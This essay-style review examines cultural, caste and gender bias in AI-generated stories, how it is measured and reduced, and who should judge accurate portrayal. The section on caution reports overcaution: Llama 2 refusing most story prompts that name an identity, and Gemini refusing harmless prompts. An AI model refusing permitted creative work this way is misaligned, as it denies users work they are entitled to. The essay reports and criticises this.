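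Direct experiments on readers of generated stories are hard to find. In the studies by Bhagat, Le Jeune and their colleagues, people marked errors or judged whether a pattern was harmful, but nobody measured their attitudes to the group before and after. Muthukumarana and colleagues didn't test any children either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies what people think of the writer when they read assisted text. Baumler and Daumé also say it is unclear whether changes in assisted writing affect readers. They cite a study in which writers relied on suggestions to different degrees but produced equally persuasive texts.

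The claim that stories reinforce stereotypes is harder to test than the claim that they change opinions. Experiments usually look for a change in opinion, but a story that confirms what a reader already believes may not change the reader's answers. It might instead make the belief last longer or harder to change. To detect that, researchers would have to follow readers for months, or show them contrary evidence and see who changes their mind.

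### Do small effects add up?

For an individual reader, the answer depends on how long each shift lasts. Suppose that every story moves a reader's view by *s*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next story. After many stories, the total approaches:

s + sr + sr² + … = s / (1 − r)

As a hypothetical example, suppose each story moves a reader by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If half of the accumulated shift remains by the next story, the total levels off at 0.1 points. If 95 percent remains, it levels off at 1 point. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session, so their study can't show how much of a shift actually remains.

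Evidence from other tasks is mixed. The bidders in Wang's experiment dropped their bias when the advice stopped, but Vassel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute in which people kept reproducing an AI's bias after they stopped using the AI.

Shifts in readers' views add up only if they go in the same direction, which is more likely when a few models with similar habits write many of the stories. A writer in the *Fabula* sessions worried that the app might lead a thousand other people to the same story. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. A small shift can have that effect because elections have a threshold for winning, but views of a culture have no obvious equivalent.

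Agarwal and colleagues argue that the effect can also grow through training. People publish text written with a Western-leaning model, developers train the next model on that text, and the next model leans further. They don't measure this loop.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides laboratory evidence for one part of such a loop. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They switched their answer in about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and the exposure increased their own bias. However, judging faces is very different from writing about Diwali, and developers choose and filter their training data. Hamilton and Mimno's evidence about lighthouses points to post-training data, so a storytelling habit can also grow without any published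 story returning to a model's training data.

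## What reduces the problem, and at what cost?

A parent who dislikes a bedtime story written by a model can change the prompt. A company that sells a storytelling app can add steps before or after the model generates text, and the model's developer can retrain it.

### Changing the prompt

Le Jeune and colleagues tested one of the easiest remedies, adding a single sentence to the prompt. They ran 3,555 prompts on their 23 models in three versions. One had no fairness instruction, one included a request for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and one included an instruction to write an unbiased story that didn't "propagate or rely on stereotypes". They then counted links between traits, as in their main study.

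| Instruction | All links | Harmful links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| No stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Forbidding stereotypes reduced the total number of links by 17 percent and the number of harmful ones by 14 percent, so it seems to have reduced links in general, including harmless ones. The overall drop is too large to be chance. The evidence on harmful links is weaker, because 30 disappeared but 17 new ones appeared. An instruction with no effect would produce a split at least that favourable about 4 percent of the time, and the result is no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons the researchers made. Some links may also have disappeared because the stories included less detail about their characters, since a story that never mentions schooling can't link it to anything.

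The paper's main text describes the fairness version as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the wording in its appendix doesn't mention diversity. The test therefore shows that a vague request for fairness does about as well as no request, but not what happens when a user asks for a mixed cast.

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, did ask for one. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo write 24 stories about people in each of 25 groups of occupations. The plain prompt asked only that each character have an ethnicity and a gender. A second prompt asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both. The researchers' own method, Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation (BAME), has three steps:

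1. Generate 24 stories with the plain prompt and sort the characters by gender and ethnicity.
2. Show the model the totals and ask it to explain them.
3. Request 24 new stories, with a demand for balance and the model's own explanation in the prompt.

Claude, for example, wrote that it created many white and Asian managers because of the business stories in its training data. The table gives the percentage of occupations for which the model wrote about exactly 12 women and 12 men.

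| Model | Plain prompt | "Equal and balanced" | BAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 64 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 84 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 44 | 32 |

BAME worked best for Claude, but the simple request worked better for Llama, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with BAME than with no remedy. The measure is strict, since it counts a batch with 13 women as unbalanced. Across all occupations, every model and prompt produced between 50 and 54 percent women, so there was little overall imbalance to correct.

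Ethnicity left more room for improvement. The researchers wanted a quarter of the characters to be of European, African, Asian or Pacific, and Hispanic descent each, and measured how far the stories were from that target:

distance = ½ Σ |observed share − target share|

With the plain prompt, 23.5 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's characters would have had to change group to match the target. With BAME, this fell to 20.3 percent, or from about 5.6 characters to 4.9 in a batch of 24 stories. Claude and Llama improved more when the researchers looked at ethnicity and gender together. With BAME, Claude's most overrepresented combination appeared at 1.3 times its target rate, down from 1.8 times.

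The explanations may not have caused this improvement. The BAME prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the simple request did not, and a model's account of its own output is poor evidence of what caused it. Running the longer request without the explanations would separate their effect from that of the added instruction.

BAME is also impractical for most users. Someone has to sort two dozen characters, and each request produces so many stories that each is only one to three sentences long. Even in a perfectly balanced cast, the characters can have stereotyped traits. Fairness instructions had a similar limit in interview scripts, where they narrowed the gap between countries mainly by making the reporter an outsider everywhere.

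Users who just want less familiar stories can try verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The user asks for several versions with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for one story tends to give its most typical one, while a request for several makes it produce alternatives. The stated probabilities are generated text too, so they may not match how often the model would really write each version. The model also has to generate several drafts for the user to get one, and those drafts could differ only superficially, such as five stories about a village festival with different heroines.

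### Adding steps in a storytelling tool

A tool can do some of this work without the user's help. *Kahani* (Hamna, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2024) describes one that writes and illustrates short stories for non-Western cultures. Given a prompt about Preeti and her friends discovering an abandoned building in Dalhousie, a hill town in northern India, GPT-4 Turbo first lists the cultural context the prompt implies, such as the region, the likely background of the name Preeti and what a local market is like. It then uses these notes to write a story of up to 500 words.

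The remaining steps prepare for the pictures. The model describes each character, giving Preeti a red woollen sweater to suit the climate, then divides the story into four scenes and writes instructions for an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The method assumes that the model already knows about Dalhousie but needs prompting to use that knowledge. This is consistent with the quiz, in which models usually knew the facts that Indian readers had corrected in the models' stories.

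Eighteen parents and teachers in India each compared two pairs of stories, without knowing which came from Kahani and which from ChatGPT-4 with its own image generator. Kahani did as well or better in 27 of the 36 comparisons. Each story's score was the product of five ratings, three of which concerned the pictures, so the result reflects the illustrations as much as the writing.

In separate ratings of the text, Kahani scored significantly higher than ChatGPT on cultural nuance (p = 0.04) and culture-specific words (p = 0.03), but not on plot (p = 0.12). The researchers ran seven such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would probably leave none of the differences significant. The participants' comments are more informative. In a story about a train journey, Kahani's heroine packs jackfruit chips and a comic book, while ChatGPT's watches the rain through the window. Participants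 liked such details and the familiar names and landmarks. These are cultural markers, though, and the study gives no good evidence that Kahani's plots were more Indian than ChatGPT's.

Participants also noticed drawbacks in Kahani's stories. Some phrases were superfluous and could make a story tedious or harder for a child to read, and outsiders might not know the local words. ChatGPT's versions were easier to understand. Kahani's first step can also introduce clichés; its notes for Preeti's story include "superstitions common in Indian culture". One participant liked a reference to Bengalis eating rice, which another reader might have marked as a cliché.

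Other tools look up facts. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compared web search with prepared collections of cultural knowledge. Models with search did better on tests of cultural facts but poorly on a test of avoiding stereotypes, perhaps because web pages often present stereotypes as facts. Human raters saw no gain in cultural awareness from either source. The collections also leaned toward the United States, which was the subject of 19 percent of the entries in one and 25 percent in another. Looking up facts may therefore prevent errors such as a statue placed in the wrong square, but it probably won't make a story's narrator sound local.

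### Asking before writing

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. A model asked to write an interview set in Lusaka could ask who will read it, and one asked for a bedtime story could ask where the child lives. In *Fabula*, a writer of South Asian origin asked whether to imagine American and European readers or South Asians who read English, and a model can't infer the answer from the writer's name.

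OpenAI already has a general rule about asking clarifying questions in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi's outline of the 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", along with "Uphold fairness" and "Be Creative". No one seems to have published a test of whether such questions improve the portrayal of cultures in stories.

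A question replaces the model's default with the user's choice, so it should help most when the user cares about the answer but forgot to specify it. It doesn't help when the user replies "you decide", and it can't stop a model from getting cultural details wrong, such as which dish is served at a wedding. Questions also take time, and a parent with a tired child may not want to answer questions about the hero's ethnicity. Stating an assumption is quicker. The model could write the story at once, say that it is set in a small American town, and offer to move it. The American town is still the default, but the user can see it.

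### Training on different text

Developers can try to change a model's defaults by training it on more text from the culture concerned, but that may not be enough. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) studied GPT-SW3, an early Swedish model trained on text in Swedish and other Nordic languages but also on a great deal of English. The most common names in its output were still Sarah and John. When prompts specified a character's race, white characters played baseball and pickleball, and Black characters played basketball. The researchers suspect that the American stereotypes came from the English text.

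Some stories also contained slurs, possibly because the Swedish text included posts from Flashback, a discussion forum with very permissive rules. In every case, another character used the slur to insult the main one. Because local text contains local prejudices, developers have to choose whose writing to use.

The Norwegian and South Korean models in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* can't show the effect of training text, because they also differ in size. A better test would train the same model with and without stories by members of a community, then have other members judge what each version writes. No one seems to have published such a test. It would be expensive, since someone would have to find the writers, pay them and agree with them on how the company training the model may use their work.

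### Making stories more varied

The simplest control over variety is temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less likely:

P(word at temperature T) ∝ P(word)^(1/T)

Suppose a model writes "he" 19 times for every "she" at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.25 changes the odds to 19^0.8, or about 10.5 to 1, so the share of "she" rises from 5 to 9 percent. "He" remains more likely at any temperature. In practice the effect can be even smaller. In *Neutrality Bites*, the University of Washington paper on animal stories, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found that changing the temperature made little difference to the characters' gender. Thennal D K and Hatzel also doubt that adjusting one word at a time can make whole narratives more varied.

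Further training looks more promising. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less or more varied than the text they should imitate, depending on the model and the data. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, brought their variety closer to that of the text in both cases, so training does not inevitably produce sameness. The paper also notes that preference training tends to reduce variety, which fits what Hamilton and Mimno suspected about the lighthouses, and that repeated training on generated text can erase rare cases.

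However, a model trained to match a collection of stories also reproduces its gaps. If one in 200 weddings in the collection were Muslim, a perfectly matched model would write Muslim weddings at the same rate. That would improve on GPT-4 Turbo's 1,200 Indian wedding stories, none of which was recorded as Muslim, but few Indian Muslims would find it satisfactory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that too much variety makes answers random and unhelpful.

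Measures of variety can mislead in another way. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which proposes a remedy during training, has a model label each story in eight ways, including the hero's name, the place, the cultural context and the narrative structure. The score is the average entropy of the labels:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₈) / 8

If a model that always wrote the same story were trained to choose evenly among 16 names and 16 places, those two entropies would each rise from 0 to 4 bits. The average of all eight entropies would rise from 0 to 1 bit, even though every story still had the same plot. Developers should therefore report the eight entropies separately.

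Another option is to steer the model towards a culture by altering its internal calculations while it writes. Veselovsky and colleagues found that this made the text less stereotypical in every language they tested except French. They used GPT-4o to judge which of two texts relied more on clichés. Because a bland text could avoid clichés by saying nothing about the culture, they also asked GPT-4o which text was more faithful. People from the cultures concerned would be better judges of both.

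### What developers measure

Companies usually describe their tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two evaluations of bias, one of political even-handedness and one called BBQ. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one, called "first-person fairness".

First-person fairness concerns how a model treats its user. OpenAI tests it by varying the user's name and checking whether the answers differ in a stereotyped way. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes an earlier study of this kind, which covered 66 tasks and six models, mostly in English. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that creative tasks showed the most bias, with a peak of 2 percent for storytelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo and generally lower figures for newer models. This result is useful for girls who might otherwise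 get duller stories than boys, but a model that told every user the same story, in which John the doctor treats Juan the patient, would show no bias on this test.

Many items in BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) describe two people from different groups, followed by a question the text doesn't answer. For example, a made-up item might say that a Dane and a Nigerian are waiting at an airport, then ask which of them has a forged passport. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. But a model writing a story about a forged passport has to choose who carries it. A model can get a near-perfect score on these questions by declining to guess and still give the passport to the Nigerian in nearly every story it writes. BBQ also scores each answer separately, while a bias in who gets the forged passport shows up only across many stories.

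In *StereoTales*, Claude Opus 4.6 apparently had 38 harmful links, the most of Anthropic's three models, despite scoring 99.7 percent on BBQ. Google's models had between 35 and 45 and OpenAI's between 22 and 33, though Le Jeune and colleagues tested too few models per company to draw firm conclusions about any company. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) made a more direct comparison by turning the English and Korean versions of BBQ into story openings with neutral placeholders for the characters. The results were inconsistent with those of the multiple-choice test.

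A single story test wouldn't be enough either. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard tests with more realistic writing tasks and found that a model's bias in one realistic task was a poor predictor of its bias in another. A developer therefore has to test bedtime stories and interview scripts separately. Google has a particular reason to test bedtime stories, since parents can create them with its Gemini Storybook.

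### When caution leaves people out

A model can avoid an offensive portrayal by avoiding the subject. Finkley and colleagues argue that this happened in the animal stories, where 57 percent of the animals were neutral or had no gender and only 2 percent were female. The table compares the models with people who completed almost the same story. The first two rows cover only stories set at a river, the only setting people were given. The other rows cover all four settings.

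| Percentage of stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| Six models, river | 2.8 | 31.6 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 62.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 40.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7 | 62.7 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2 | 27.9 | 71.9 |

Avoiding gender explains only part of the shortage of female animals. When people chose a gender, they chose female about a quarter of the time. If the models had done the same in the 34.4 percent of river stories where they chose one, 8.7 percent of the animals would have been female. Only 2.8 percent were, so more than half of the drop from 13.4 percent came from the models' preference for "he". GPT-5.1 avoided gender less often than people did and still made hardly any animals female.

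Avoidance makes the skew harder to see, because someone who counted only the male animals at the river would find fewer from the models than from people. It is unknown whether developers caused this avoidance deliberately. Walsh told UW News that her team hypothesizes that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, but "it" is also ordinary English for an animal, and people used neutral wording for 64 percent of birds.

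Refusal is a blunter form of avoidance. Devinney and colleagues asked Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, for short texts such as a story about somebody going shopping. It refused, wholly or partly, 3.9 percent of prompts about "someone" or "a person" and 55.4 percent of those that named an identity, such as "a Muslim woman". The rate was 9.8 percent for "a man" and 92.2 percent for "a white Christian", so the refusals weren't limited to minorities. The researchers argue that safety training had taught the model to treat identity itself as improper, so a user who asked for a story about somebody like herself could get a lecture on respect. When Llama 2 did write about trans people, it often portrayed them as inspiring examples of being true to oneself.

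GPT-SW3, which had no such safety training, wrote about race readily but also produced the slurs, so removing the caution has a drawback too. Outright refusal now seems much rarer, given that Le Jeune and colleagues collected stories about Muslim, transgender and homeless characters from all 23 models they tested.

Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers distribute genders more evenly among characters instead of leaving gender out. A storytelling app could do this without retraining the model, by picking a character's gender at random and adding it to the prompt. Doing the same with ethnicity is riskier, because naming a group also leads models to add traits they associate with it. Random casting can also produce absurd results in historical settings, as when Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms in 2024.

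## Who decides what counts as an accurate portrayal?

Hardly anyone would call a picture of Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms accurate, but most portrayals are harder to judge. In one invented story, Kavitha, a schoolteacher in the southern Indian city of Madurai, is marrying Suresh, an engineer. Both families are Brahmins, the highest-ranked caste group. In the morning Suresh performs the Kashi Yatra, a ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce the world until the bride's father persuades him to stay and marry. In the afternoon his mother asks for a car, and Kavitha's father sells a field to pay for it.

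Somebody who calls this story accurate could mean any of four things:

- It is true in its facts, so the customs, places and laws are as the story describes them.
- It is proportionate, so that across many such stories, groups and events appear about as often as they do in the population.
- It is recognisable to the people it portrays.
- It is fair, in that it doesn't invite readers to think something false or unjust about them.

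Tamil Brahmins perform the Kashi Yatra, and although India banned dowry (payments from the bride's family to the groom's) in 1961, many families still pay it. A model can easily get such details wrong. One participant recruited by Bhagat and colleagues objected that a GPT-4 story had misattributed the Kashi Yatra.

Whether a portrayal is proportionate depends on the model's other stories. If most of its Tamil weddings were Brahmin, it would overrepresent Brahmins, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the dominant castes in the Indian audit. But even a proportionate model would look one-sided to some readers. About 14 percent of Indians are Muslim, so someone who read ten wedding stories from such a model would have a 22 percent chance (0.86¹⁰) of finding no Muslim couple in them.

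Readers may disagree about whether the story is recognisable. A Brahmin reader in Madurai may know the ritual well but resent the demand for a car, because nobody in her family ever made one. A Dalit neighbour whose father sold land to pay for her wedding may recognise only the demand. Whether the story is fair also depends on the audience. Readers in Madurai see a story about one grasping mother-in-law, but a reader in Chicago who knows no other story about an Indian wedding may conclude that Indian families use their sons' weddings to make money.

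Improving the story in one way can make it worse in another. Without the car, the story would give the Chicago reader a kinder view of Indian families. But if models always left out dowry, their stories would hide a common practice that has ruined some brides' families. A model can also match the census when its characters are counted individually and still write unlikely marriages between them, as the Indian audit suggested.

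### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024, a new feature in Google's Gemini app for creating images of people produced demographically varied images that contradicted historical fact. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app seemed to refuse to depict white people. Google suspended the feature three weeks after its launch and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

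Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the error in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, so someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the app to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for a Black teacher, a white vet or people in a particular historical setting should get what they ask for.

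This rule, to vary whatever the prompt leaves open and keep whatever it fixes, is sensible for easy cases. But "a wedding in India" fixes the country and leaves open the region, religion and caste. Someone has to judge that a Muslim groom would correct a real omission, while a Norwegian groom added for variety would make little sense. Raghavan doesn't say how the tuning worked or who at Google decided which prompts should produce a range.

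History also has more exceptions than the rule suggests. A few thousand Indian prisoners of war joined a legion in the German army, so a picture of an Indian in a German uniform could be accurate, but it would be a badly misleading answer to a request for a typical German soldier. How the audience interprets a portrayal matters too. The musical *Hamilton* cast Black and Latino actors as the founders of the United States. Theatregoers understood the casting as a choice, so few left with a false belief about George Washington, whereas Gemini's users had no cue to interpret its images that way.

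### Candidates for the job

Nobody collected census data to make a model look good or bad, and anyone can repeat the sums. But it can only settle questions of proportion, not whether Suresh's mother is a believable character, and it gives strange answers for small groups. India's 2011 census counted about 57,000 Parsis, or one Indian in 21,000. A model that matched that proportion would write about a Parsi wedding once in 21,000 stories, so almost no reader would ever see one.

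Developers decide many of these questions whether they want to or not, because a model has to write something when a prompt leaves a detail open. The public at least knows who they are, and Google could withdraw a faulty feature within weeks, which no panel of historians could have done. But Google had also written the faulty rule in private. Companies also want to avoid embarrassment, and they can often do that without making portrayals more accurate, for example by having a model refuse to write about weddings at all.

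Developers can leave the decision to paid raters. Le Jeune and colleagues didn't judge which associations in StereoTales were harmful, because their labels would have brought their own cultural assumptions into the results. Instead, they paid 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge them, with about eight people rating each association. Using several raters reduces the influence of any one person's views, but it can't remove an assumption that most British people share. The associations came from stories in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian. People in Lucknow might object either more or less strongly than people in Leeds to a link between rural life and illiteracy.

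One defence of this choice is that many of the associations, such as the one between low income and little schooling, aren't peculiar to any country. The raters also had a narrower task than judging whether a story was true to life in Lucknow. In TALES, Bhagat and colleagues gave that broader task to natives of each place, but used only one per story, and they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. Using several natives for each story would be better than either arrangement, but would cost more.

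Scholars are most useful for cultures that no living person has experienced, such as that of the Vikings. They can also correct locals, like the reader who denied that there was a desert near Jodhpur. Their weakness is that they may study what their discipline has taught them to look for. For example, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that researchers often measure diversity by skin tone, although many societies divide people mainly along other lines.

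The user who asked for the story knows what it is for. If a mother in Madurai wants a bedtime story for her daughter about a wedding without a dowry, it is hard to see why anyone should overrule her. But the user often isn't the person portrayed. Somebody in Chicago could enjoy a comedy they requested about Indian in-laws without ever learning that the family performs another community's ritual. The user's satisfaction shows that the story met their expectations, but those expectations may be stereotypes.

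### What members of a culture look for

Qadri and colleagues studied how people judge pictures of their own cultures without being given a rating scale. They recruited 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts about their own lives and surroundings, commented individually on the resulting images, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined.

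They call this a thick evaluation, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's discussion of a wink. A thin description records only that an eye closed, while a thick one explains what the wink meant to the people involved. Much of what the participants noticed was thick in this sense. The researchers sorted it into five kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark, has the wrong shape |
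| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach |
| Specificity | A sari comes from a different region |
| Coherence | People go boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

An outsider could look up whether a portrayal is incorrect, but not whether it fails in the other ways. The beards show why those matter. Plenty of Pakistani men have beards, so no single picture was false, but participants objected to what the pictures suggested to foreigners when every man had one. The car in the wedding story would raise the same concern.

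Participants sometimes couldn't explain why a picture felt wrong and said only that it had a certain "vibe". Qadri and colleagues take this as evidence that lived experience can't always be turned into a checklist, which is plausible. Such judgements are also hard to contest, because a developer told that a story has the wrong vibe can't tell whether the reader is objecting to the sari or the car, or reacting to something in their own past.

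The method is slow, and the researchers concede that it conflicts with the industry's preference for tests that work at scale. No workshop could have read the half-million stories in the 2023 audit. Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluations to complement thin ones. To combine the two, members of a culture could say which details matter in a story, and software could then count those details across thousands of stories. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the five kinds of judgement suit text as well as images.

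### Should a group have the last word?

Many people would go further and say that members of a group should have final authority over its portrayal. The argument might run as follows:

1. Whether a portrayal is accurate depends partly on what its customs, clothes and words mean to the people who live with them.
2. Members of the group know these meanings better than anyone else.
3. Members also suffer most when the portrayal is wrong.
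4. Whoever knows most about a question and has most to lose from a wrong answer should have the final say on it.
5. So members of a group should have the final say on its portrayal.

The workshops strongly support premise 1, but they support premise 2 only for groups much smaller than a nation. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, with egg-breaking contests. Another participant had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. Premise 3 is usually true, although a flattering portrayal can also hurt the group's weakest members, such as brides whose families go into debt.

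Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Politicians know their own motives best and have the most to lose from a hostile biography, but few people think they should have the right to approve its text. A defender of the argument could reply that politicians can answer back, while a minority that others have long described often can't. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument about power as well as knowledge.

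Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the best-known philosophical essay on this question, is about power. One of its opening examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote in the first person as a Native woman. Alcoff recounts that in 1988 a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and Cameron agreed. The writers' objection would have applied even if the novels had been accurate in every detail.

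Alcoff argues that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often strengthened the oppression they meant to oppose, but she rejects simple bans on speaking for others. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list three rules she considers, with a problem for each. People could speak only for their own group, but groups have no clear boundaries. They could speak only for themselves, but then they might abandon a duty to speak out against oppression. Or some people could have permission to speak for others, but somebody would have to choose them.

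The strictest of these rules would be absurd for language models, because a model has no ethnicity and so could not write about any human characters. Alcoff herself proposes that people who want to speak for others ask themselves why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, to whom they are accountable, and what effect their words are likely to have. A company with a storytelling app could answer at least the last two questions by giving readers from the portrayed group a way to complain and by testing what other readers take from the stories.

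#### Members disagree

Participants in the Pakistani workshop debated whether pictures of their cities should include electricity poles. One said ambassadors would want a spotless Pakistan, but the people in the room wanted the poles and the stray cats. They also argued about women's clothes. One woman defended traditional dress as typical of the bazaar, although she didn't always dress that way herself. Another participant asked that at least one picture in four show a woman from "a modern society".

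That request suggests a good reply to the objection. A model writes many stories, so members don't have to agree on a single portrayal, only on a range that includes theirs. They would still have to agree on whether the modern woman appears in one story in four or one in forty. Discussion can help, and participants said they noticed more as a group, but some arguments ended without agreement. Agreeing on a range also doesn't settle what should go into any single story, such as the one a child hears tonight.

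#### Elites speak for everyone

The community members whom outsiders consult tend to be educated and well connected. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, a Black American of Nigerian descent, is uneasy when people in elite settings ask him to speak for poor Black people. Berkowitz (2020) reports in *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* that Táíwò thinks the practice does more to preserve elites than to change anything. In India, a developer who recruited Tamils through a university or technology company to ask about weddings would probably hear from many Brahmins.

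Some people become spokespersons for a group even though no one in it chose them. Wendy Salkin, a philosopher at Stanford, gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom others treat as speaking for all Black people (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*). Townsend and Lupin add that outsiders may keep treating someone as a spokesperson even after that person protests.

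A supporter of group authority can fairly answer that these are faults in how outsiders choose members, and that handing the decision back to a company in California would hardly make it less elitist. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a more careful way to choose. The Microsoft-led project involved two Kenyan organisations, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and a US organisation for little people. A designated lead at each organisation worked with members to assemble 400 photographs showing how they wanted to appear. The lead then rated generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings.

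The trained models matched the leads' ratings significantly better than standard automatic measures did. One organisation supplied fewer than the planned 300 ratings, and its results were unreliable. The lead had at least earned a mandate before rating anything. But the scores came from a single rater, so they don't show how many members would have disagreed, and people with the same disability outside the organisation had no say.

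#### Members can stereotype themselves

People also learn about their own group from films, schoolbooks and tourist posters. One Sri Lankan participant in the workshops wanted generated pictures to include more national symbols, such as the national bird and the Naa tree. People would soon accuse a foreign illustrator of cliché for putting the national bird in every scene. Members of a group may also prefer a portrayal that is more positive than the average member's situation. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted images of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

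It would be patronising to tell Sri Lankans that they have misunderstood Sri Lanka, and people often use a familiar symbol knowing that it is one. The Kenyan choice is also easy to defend as fair, even if it shows more blind professionals than a survey would find. The researchers call this "preferred representation" and don't claim that it is the same as accuracy. The distinction matters because a group can be entitled to ask for a hopeful picture without everyone else having to treat it as typical.

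Given these objections, members still have a strong claim to be heard, but not to final authority over every kind of accuracy. They are the best judges of whether a story is recognisable, and a developer should check their factual objections before dismissing them. But they have no special knowledge of how often families across India demand cars. The most direct way to find out what readers in Chicago will conclude from Kavitha's wedding is to ask them.

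### Testing with local students

One project has already involved members of several cultures on a large scale, though with images rather than stories. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. They chose cities outside the capitals and, in India, avoided the biggest urban centres. Each university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 staff, with a target of 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks. Payment averaged $120 to $150 per person.

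The students first attended workshops on the harms image models can cause, then wrote prompts that drew on local life, in any language they liked. For each prompt, they saw 12 images from several models, without the models' names. When an image seemed harmful, they submitted it with notes on the harm, the identity it affected, how the prompt had produced it, and what the image showed. Staff checked the submissions, and the researchers reviewed new prompts with them every week.

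The result was 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images. A request for a "bride in Indian marriage" produced only images of North Indian ceremonies, which a student in Karnataka, in the south, noticed at once. When a Ghanaian student asked for a surgeon who was Ewe, a West African people, a model produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. Students also objected that a "South Indian street vendor" was almost always dark-skinned. Skin tone therefore mattered to these students, though researchers shouldn't assume it matters everywhere.

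In an earlier online contest with mostly North American participants, 74 percent of prompts contained a culturally specific term, compared with 58 percent in PLACES. The students' references covered a wider range of subjects, including food, rituals and social life, while the contest's leaned towards art. Local participation therefore changed what people tested more than how often they mentioned culture.

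Rastogi and colleagues note that all the participants were students, who are younger, better educated and probably more familiar with Western media than other people in their communities. The training materials were in English. The work can also be distressing. The Punjab partnership paid for a counsellor, and about 39 percent of the students there used the service. Anyone who uses the same procedure for stories should budget for a counsellor too.

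Some of the objections are hard to turn into rules. Students flagged Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo in their community in Ghana, and a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Another submission came from the prompt "A priest in an affair". Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do in such cases. A model that refused them all could not write about a fisherman who breaks the taboo to feed his children, or about a priest who has an affair, as many novels do.

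### Villains, satire and types

The sixteenth-century English poet Philip Sidney defended fiction against charges of inaccuracy by arguing that poets never lie, because they never claim that their stories are true. Stories also need characters who behave badly, and those characters have to belong to some group. A writer who wants to attack dowry, for example, needs a character like the mother-in-law who demands a car from the bride's family. If some groups could veto villains drawn from their own members, all villains would come from the groups without a veto, and characters from the other groups would all be blameless bystanders.

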